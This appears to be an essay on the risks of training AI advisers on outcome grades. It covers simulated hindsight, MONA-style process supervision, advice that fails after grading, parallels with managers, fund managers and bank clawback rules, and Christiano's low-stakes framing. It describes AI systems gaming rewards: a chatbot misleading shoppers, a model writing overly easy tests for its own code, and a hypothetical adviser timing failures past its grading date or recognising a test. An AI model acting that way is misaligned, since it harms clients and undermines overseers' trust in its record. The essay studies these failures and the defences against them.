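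The claim that simulated outcomes are enough is much less certain. In the shop, the product table already contained the consequence of buying a television, so the simulator had almost nothing to predict. To simulate the heat-pump maker's move into a neighbouring country, a simulator would have to predict demand, prices and the market leader's response, which is as hard as giving the advice.

The argument about independent mistakes also protects clients less than it seems to. Independent mistakes remove the reward for deceiving the client, but the adviser is still rewarded for recommending whatever the simulator overrates. Suppose plan A succeeds 50 per cent of the time in reality but 80 per cent of the time in the simulator, while plan B succeeds 65 per cent of the time in both. An adviser trained on simulated outcomes will learn to recommend A. It will do so sincerely, and its forecasts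 will be very well calibrated when checked against the simulator, but its clients' chance of success will be 15 percentage points lower than with B. Running more simulations would only make the adviser more confident in A.

Simulation has one advantage over waiting, which is that a simulator can run both plans for the same client, while only one plan's real result can ever be observed. To make good use of this, a developer could check the simulator against real outcomes for a random sample of cases, separately for each kind of recommendation. A hundred real cases of plan A would yield about 50 successes, give or take 5, enough to show that a forecast of 80 was wrong. But the check has to wait for the real outcomes, and until then simulated hindsight is a surrogate outcome like any other. It seems well suited to teaching a chatbot not to lie about facts that the developer already has on file,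 but Liang and colleagues say that complex, multi-stage decisions will need something more elaborate.

### Rewarding results or rewarding reasoning

Rewarding an AI adviser for real outcomes raises a different worry, which is that it may produce them in ways nobody wanted, for example by steering events. Suppose an adviser helps a firm set a profit target in January, and its reward in December depends on whether the firm reaches it. The adviser can get more reward by proposing low targets, or by recommending cuts to research that will hurt the firm later. Forecasts can affect events too, so an adviser that only makes forecasts might learn to make ones that help cause the outcomes they predict.

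An adviser might also come to rely on methods that nobody understands. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division from GRPO, their model became less overconfident, but some of its reasoning turned into sentence fragments that switched between English and Chinese. They had to add penalties for gibberish and for failing to explain an answer, so the final reward no longer depended on outcomes alone. They count the readable reasoning as a strength of their method, but Bereket and Leskovec warn that a model's well-calibrated predictions don't necessarily come from the careful reasoning about uncertainty that it writes down. If the written reasons aren't the real ones, a client can't use them to tell when the method will stop working.

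Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), argued that developers should reward a system's reasoning rather than its outcomes. People would break a task into steps they can understand and judge each step, so that the system's answers deserve trust because of how it reached them. Their main reasons were that this can work for questions whose outcomes arrive too late or never, such as long-range forecasts and policy choices, and that it should also be safer, because a system trained only on a measure of success will exploit any flaw in the measure.

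In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. An overseer scores each step when the AI takes it, including how useful the step is likely to be later, and nothing that happens afterwards changes the reward for that step. In the profit example, a reviewer would score the proposed target in January, and the adviser would get no reward in December for having set it low. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, which rewarded it for passing its own tests, the model learned to write tests that were too easy, but with MONA it did not.

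One objection is that approval brings back the problem that outcome grading was meant to solve. If the reviewer can't tell a good target from a bad one in January, MONA will train the adviser to propose targets that look good to the reviewer and to avoid good ideas that the reviewer doesn't recognise. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned partly from the results of games against itself. In a game it won against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it played a move that professional commentators first thought was a mistake. An overseer who scored that move by its apparent merit would probably have marked it down.

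Han and colleagues make a related objection to another live forecasting system, Echo, which uses a rubric to reward a model for its research process. They argue that this leaves a gap between what the training rewards and the accuracy clients want. Any rubric leaves such a gap, but their experiments don't show how large it is, because they didn't train the same model both with the rubric and with accuracy as the reward.

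MONA has the limits that the reply describes, but a reviewer's judgment can improve. Suppose a firm finds after three years that the targets its reviewers approved were consistently too low. It can change the guidance it gives them, and they will then approve better targets. The adviser benefits from the outcomes but never gets a reward for engineering one. This is slower than training on results directly, and it isn't completely safe. A firm that keeps revising its guidance until the results look good is also selecting for good-looking results, though people can at least ask why each revision helped.

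The better approach depends on how much the adviser can influence the outcome. Rewarding results directly is reasonable for forecasts of rainfall, or of national heat-pump sales if few people see the forecast. When a client will act on a recommendation, the developer has more reason to reward reasoning that a reviewer has approved, and to use the outcomes to check the reviewer's judgment.

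## Advice that fails after it has been graded

Whether a developer trains an adviser on outcomes or only checks its reviewers against them, someone eventually has to stop waiting and assign a grade. A failure that becomes visible only after that doesn't lower the adviser's grade.

Suppose a chamber of commerce is choosing between two AI systems to advise its member firms on borrowing. Of the firms that follow system A, 10 per cent get into trouble, always within a year. Of those that follow system B, 30 per cent get into trouble, but only a tenth of these failures show within a year, because B favours loans with low initial repayments. A grader who stops after twelve months counts 10 failures per 100 clients for A and 3 for B, so the chamber picks B, which will harm three times as many firms.

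### Why nobody has to cheat

The one-year grade measures the true failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that appear within the year. For A that is 0.10 × 1 = 0.10, and for B it is 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03. Lowering either number improves the grade, and the grader can't tell which one has fallen. Adding clients doesn't help, because with 10,000 clients for each system the 7-point gap is about twenty standard errors wide, and the grader would be almost certain, wrongly, that B fails less often. Survival estimates don't help either, because they rely on older cases for information about later months, and here nobody has followed any case past month twelve.

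Choosing the system with the better grade is enough to cause the error, even if neither system has any information about the grading window. Training on the grades is also enough. Suppose a model starts by giving A's kind of advice to half its clients and B's kind to the rest, and each round of training reproduces each kind in proportion to the share of clients who were doing well after a year. Each round then multiplies the odds of B's advice by 0.97/0.90, or about 1.08. After 30 rounds, the model gives B's advice to 90 per cent of clients. Failures within a year have fallen from 6.5 to 3.7 per cent, which looks like steady progress, but total failures have risen from 20 to 28 per cent.

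Stronger optimisation makes this worse. Suppose only one in ten of the plans a model drafts is like B's, and the rest are like A's. If the model drafts several plans for each client and submits the one with the best expected grade at one year, it will submit a plan like B's whenever it has drafted one.

| Plans drafted per client | Chance of submitting a plan like B's | Failures within a year | All failures |
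|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.3% | 12% |
| 4 | 34% | 7.6% | 17% |
| 16 | 81% | 4.3% | 26% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 3.0% | 30% |

The harm depends on what other drafts the search can find. If some drafts failed only 2 per cent of the time, and always before grading, the same search would pick those and clients would benefit. Strong optimisation is dangerous when plans that fail after grading are easier to find than better plans, which is more likely once training has removed the obvious mistakes.

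A longer window helps only if it includes enough of the later failures. Suppose B's failures arrive evenly, at 3 per 100 clients a year for ten years. After three years B has 9 failures per 100 clients, still fewer than A's 10. B falls behind only in the fourth year, when its total reaches 12.

### An adviser that plans around the date

B's failures stay where they are when the grader moves the date. An adviser that knew the date and aimed for a good grade would move them. If the chamber extended the window from one year to four, such an adviser could recommend loans that fall due in month 49. A medical adviser could put off a revealing scan until after its grade. (Overtreatment would be safer still, since an unnecessary operation may never look like a failure.)

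A company can test whether a model's advice depends on the grading date without waiting for any outcomes. It gives the model the same files twice, with a note saying that the advice will be graded after 12 months the first time and after 48 the second, and compares the recommendations. The best loan for a client doesn't depend on when the adviser is graded, so if the repayment dates change with the note, the company has found a serious fault. If they don't change, that is weaker evidence that the model is sound, because it may have learned the usual grading window during training and ignore the note, or it may recognise the test.

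### Managers who borrow from next year

Company managers have long known when they will be graded, because investors judge them on each period's earnings. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) models managers who can raise this year's earnings by reducing next year's by a larger amount, for example by cutting back the service that keeps clients loyal. Investors see this year's earnings but not what managers did to raise them.

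In the model, a manager sells a fraction π of their shares each year at the market price and keeps the rest. Investors give this year's earnings a weight of α₀ when they forecast later ones, so with a discount rate of *r*, an extra dollar of earnings raises the value of the shares by α₀/*r*. The manager keeps borrowing until one more dollar today would cost

(1 + *r*)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα₀/*r*)

dollars next year. A manager who sells no shares stops at 1 + *r*, which is best for the firm. If *r* is 10 per cent, π is 10 per cent and α₀ is 0.2, the figure is (1.1/0.9) × 1.2 = 1.47. The manager then gives up $1.47 next year for the last extra dollar today, although anything above $1.10 makes the firm poorer.

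Investors in the model expect managers to inflate earnings, so they mark down every firm's figures. They would also mark down the figures of a manager who stopped inflating, which would make that manager look worse than they were, so nobody stops. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. A grader who knew that AI advisers were delaying failures until after the grading window, and lowered every grade to allow for it, would put an honest adviser in the same position.

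This behaviour is hard to detect. Accounts show what a company spends on a new factory, so Stein expects managers to cut investments that the accounts don't separate from ordinary costs. Share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments, and the economist Michael Jensen took this as a sign that managers have no reason to hold back. Stein replies that managers who demand excessive returns will announce only exceptionally good projects, which investors should welcome. Likewise, an adviser's good record on the few long-term plans it recommends wouldn't show that it recommends enough of them.

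The paper's evidence about real managers is modest. It cites a survey of about 500 large companies in which American executives ranked a rising share price second among nine objectives and Japanese executives ranked it last. The survey measured executives' priorities, but not whether any of them cut a good investment.

### Fund managers who hide rare losses

Stein's managers lose a little every year, but a fund manager can also look excellent for years and then lose everything at once. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2008) shows that managers with no skill can imitate the results of skilled ones.

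An unskilled fund manager can imitate a skilled one by selling insurance against a rare disaster. Suppose the skilled manager beats the market by 5 per cent every year. The unskilled manager can copy that record by making a fair bet each year that gains 5 per cent with probability 1/1.05, or 95.2 per cent, and otherwise loses the whole fund. After five years, 0.952⁵ = 78 per cent of such managers will have exactly the same record as the skilled one. They collect performance fees on the gains, and their investors bear the loss when it comes.

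In *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young prove that if a fee structure has no penalty for poor performance, unskilled managers can earn fees at least as high, per dollar of expected returns, as those of the most skilled. Penalties reduce the problem, but unskilled managers can still capture a substantial part of the fees meant for skilled ones. An AI system that learned to recommend the kind of bets these managers make would also have a good record until a disastrous loss.

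Professional liability can have the same delay without any deception. A lawyer's mistake in a will may not surface until the client dies thirty years later. Insurers call such business "long-tail", and it makes their staff hard to grade because claims arrive long after premiums. An underwriter who charges too little will win customers and seem successful for years. An insurer that promotes people based on this year's profit will tend to promote that underwriter.

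### Experiments on AI systems

Human managers and underwriters have careers and bonuses that an AI model lacks, so these parallels can only suggest how an AI adviser would behave. Some experiments from 2025 and 2026 are more directly relevant. In the clearest, the RLHS study by Liang and colleagues, a chatbot misled shoppers after being trained on immediate ratings, which were given before any failure could appear.

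DeepMind's MONA experiment with easy tests showed that ordinary training can teach a model to prepare for a later reward. FutureWorld discarded questions whose answers came late. If late answers differ from those that arrived on time, its models learned from a biased sample, but Han and colleagues did not measure whether they differ.

None of these three studies gave a model a distant grading date and checked whether its failures shifted to after that date. They are good evidence that training on an early grade can harm clients, at least in an artificial shop, but they provide little evidence about whether an AI adviser would deliberately plan for its failures to come after grading.

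### Random dates and random follow-up

Keeping the grading date secret, or drawing it by lot, stops an adviser from timing failures to come just after it. It does less to prevent selection for advice that fails late, and how much it helps depends on how late the dates can be. If the grade is equally likely to come at the end of the first, second or third year, system B averages 6 failures per 100 clients and still does better than A, which has 10. If the date can fall at the end of any of ten years with equal chance, B averages 16.5 and does worse than A. Secrecy may also become less effective over time, since a model that receives thousands of grades in training can learn roughly when they come without being told.

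Late dates are expensive because somebody has to keep track of every client in the meantime. It is cheaper to grade everyone at one year and follow a random 5 per cent to the end. Each later failure in that sample then counts 20 times, because it stands for 20 clients. Of 10,000 clients of system B, 300 fail in the first year. The grader follows 485 of the other 9,700 and can expect 135 of them to fail, so the estimate is

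300 + 20 × 135 = 3,000 failures,

or 30 per cent, which is the true figure. Its standard error is about 2 points, small enough to rank A above B with confidence.

The grader should draw the sample of clients after the adviser has given its advice, so that the adviser can't treat those clients differently. The grader must then keep in touch with them. Suppose a third of the firms that fail stop answering, and the grader drops them. That leaves 90 failures among 440 firms, and the estimated failure rate falls from 30 to 23 per cent.

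The sample can also miss rare disasters. If late failures ruin one client in 1,000, a sample of 500 will include none of those clients 61 per cent of the time, and any it does include will each count as 20. In training, the average penalty would be right, but the part for late failures would fall entirely on one case in twenty, so the updates would be erratic. Following fewer clients saves money but not time, since the last results still take ten years.

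### Charging for open risk and searching for late failures

A grader who can't wait can estimate the failures that may still come and add them to the adviser's failure rate now. Insurers do much the same when they set money aside for claims that nobody has reported yet. Adding the same amount to every adviser's rate wouldn't change the ranking. With 10 points added to each, A would have 20 per cent and B 13. The estimate has to depend on features of the advice that predict late failures, such as repayments that jump after the first year. An accurate estimate would add 27 points for B and nothing for A, and would rank them correctly after one year.

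Like any surrogate outcome, the charge creates an incentive to give advice that exploits its errors. If it leaves out the risk of a tax bill in year three, training will favour plans that lead to one. Tracking a random 5 per cent of clients would reveal this only in year three or later.

The grader could ask an AI model to forecast the late failures and base the penalty on its answer. In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls relying on our ability to incentivise very long-term predictions "basically a dead end". One difficulty is that the grader can't check the forecast any sooner than the failure it predicts would appear.

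A reviewer can also look for late failures before anyone acts on the advice, by working out how the plan could go wrong after the grading date, for instance which debts fall due and which guarantees run out. This can expose the fund manager's bet at once, because an investor who sees that a fund is selling disaster insurance knows about the risk before a disaster happens. According to *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones based on returns alone, and postponing bonuses won't end the gaming unless managers also reveal their positions and strategies.

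Even a mediocre search can help. Suppose reviewers reject 60 per cent of plans like B's and 10 per cent of plans like A's. If they start with equal numbers of each, 31 per cent of the plans that pass will be like B's, and the overall failure rate will fall from 20 to 16 per cent. Most of that gain could disappear if the developer also trained the adviser to get past the reviewers, because the plans that pass would increasingly be ones whose faults the reviewers can't see. It would be safer to keep the reviewers' verdicts out of the training reward, or at least to exclude some reviewers' verdicts from training entirely.

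### Deferred pay and clawback

Regulators have tried to make bankers care about failures that surface after bonuses are awarded. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, describes malus as reducing a deferred bonus that the employee doesn't yet own, and clawback as making the employee return a bonus already paid.

The current bonus rules, in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA Rulebook* (2025), took effect on 16 October 2025. For staff whose decisions materially affect the bank's risk, a bank must defer at least 40 per cent of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60 per cent of anything above that, for at least four years. It must be able to claw the bonus back for at least seven years, even from people who have left, and can extend this to at least ten years for senior managers if there is an investigation. Small banks are exempt, as are staff who earn no more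 than £660,000 and receive no more than a third of it as a bonus.

On a bonus of £1 million, the deferred part is 0.4 × £660,000 + 0.6 × £340,000 = £468,000. The bank may pay this in four equal yearly instalments, so after the third only £117,000 is left to cut. The previous rules were stricter for senior managers, requiring deferral for at least seven years with no payments in the first three.

Some evidence supports the choice of four years. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) reports an internal analysis in which 70 per cent of the bad outcomes of risk-taking came to light within four years of the decision, but less than half within three. More than half surfaced after three years, when a bank paying as fast as the rules allow would have had at most a quarter of the deferred bonus left. Three in ten surfaced after the four-year minimum deferral was over. The true share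 could be higher, because such an analysis can't include undiscovered failures.

The regulator accepts that shorter deferral may let more failures surface too late, but considers the risk manageable. It expects banks to freeze payments to anyone under investigation, and lets banks cut a later year's bonus for an earlier year's failure. It settled on four years partly to bring UK rules closer to those abroad, so that banks could compete for staff.

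These figures cover when failures surface, not whether deferral makes bankers more careful, and the theory on that is mixed. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, find that moderate deferral reliably increases a manager's effort to control risk only if the manager has good enough alternatives elsewhere. Otherwise the effect depends on how information about the risks arrives over time. In their model, strict deferral requirements backfire. The fund manager's bet also shows why waiting a few more years may not be enough. After a five-year record and four years of deferral, 64 per cent of the unskilled managers would still have suffered no loss and keep everything.

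The rules for fund managers may become looser still. According to Mondaq's *FCA Remuneration Reform*, the Financial Conduct Authority's preferred proposal in a 2026 consultation would let the boards of investment and fund management firms decide whether to defer pay at all. An alternative in the consultation would keep mandatory deferral for larger firms.

### Retired models and advisers with nothing to lose

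If deferred pay works, it is because bankers care today about money they could lose in 2031. A model has no bonus to lose, and a later grade can change it only through further training. That training won't happen once the developer has retired the model, so deferral and clawback have no effect on the model itself. Secret grading dates have the same weakness, because if models last a year, training can use only the grades that arrive within that year.

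A penalty for open risk still works even if the model is retired before its advice fails, because the grader applies the penalty while the model is in training or under consideration. Searching before acting doesn't depend on the model's future either. Random follow-up can't improve a retired model, but it can show which penalties to raise for its successor and which clients still have time to change course.

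The company that sold the advice may have something to lose even if the model doesn't. The chamber of commerce could hold back 40 per cent of the vendor's fee for four years and reserve the right to recover the rest. This would give the vendor a reason to look for late failures before releasing a model. But a vendor that charges £50 per recommendation would lose little by refunding a client who lost £500,000, and a start-up that expects to close or sell itself within two years has even less to fear. The contract would need to make the vendor pay part of the client's loss and carry insurance in case it can't.

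### When the failure can't be undone

A late grade can help the client only if there is still time to change course, and other people only if they haven't acted yet. A death in surgery is irreversible, but a record of 1,000 operations can still improve the advice given to the next patient. Outcome grading fails when too much of the harm has happened or become unavoidable before the first failure appears.

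An AI adviser can reach that point quickly because one model serves many people. Suppose a system advises 1,000 firms a week, its advice fails 30 per cent of the time, and failures take two years to show. By the time the first failure appears, about 104,000 firms have followed the advice. It will fail for about 31,000 of them unless they can still reverse what they did.

Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect more data and retrain the system. Developers can then correct mistakes before they add up to much. In his formal version, ρ is the most that any one decision can matter, and *k* is the delay, counted in decisions, before the developer can use a model trained on the latest data. Over *T* decisions, the system should fall short of an aligned one,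 meaning one that does what we want, by at most some multiple of

ρ*k*√*T*.

This bound is useful only if ρ*k*, the damage that the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

Christiano's *k* covers the time needed for training, but a developer who learns from outcomes has to add the feedback lag. Suppose one bad recommendation costs a firm £10,000. If the developer could learn the outcome and retrain within a day, the system would make about 143 recommendations in that time, and ρ*k* would be £1.4 million. With a two-year lag, it would be just over £1 billion. The lag alone may turn a low-stakes setting into a high-stakes one.

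The selection effect remains even when the stakes are low. Christiano's argument that retraining will fix mistakes assumes a good objective, and a one-year failure rate is a bad one. Retraining on it more often would only lead the model to B's advice sooner. He also warns that a situation can deteriorate through many tiny changes that people don't understand, even if no single decision matters much. A reader commenting on the essay thinks existing techniques have largely solved the low-stakes problem, but that would still leave decisions for which retraining comes too late.

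In a high-stakes setting, a single decision can outweigh all the others. Suppose a government asks an AI system whether to release insects carrying a self-spreading gene that would wipe out a crop pest. The system recommends the release, which has a 2 per cent chance of destroying the country's pollinators twenty years later. Every grade until then will be favourable. If the pollinators then die, the grader will learn that the risk was real only when it is too late to recall the insects. Giving that case a weight of 20 would not undo the damage, and no vendor could pay for it.

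The government would have to look for the danger beforehand and split the decision into smaller ones that it can reverse. It could begin with a gene that dies out after a few generations, or release the insects on a remote island. The chamber of commerce could limit a new adviser to 100 firms until the first two-year results arrive, which would risk about 30 failures instead of 31,000. But the pollinators might take twenty years to die on the island too, so a favourable result after five years would not show that the wider release is safe.
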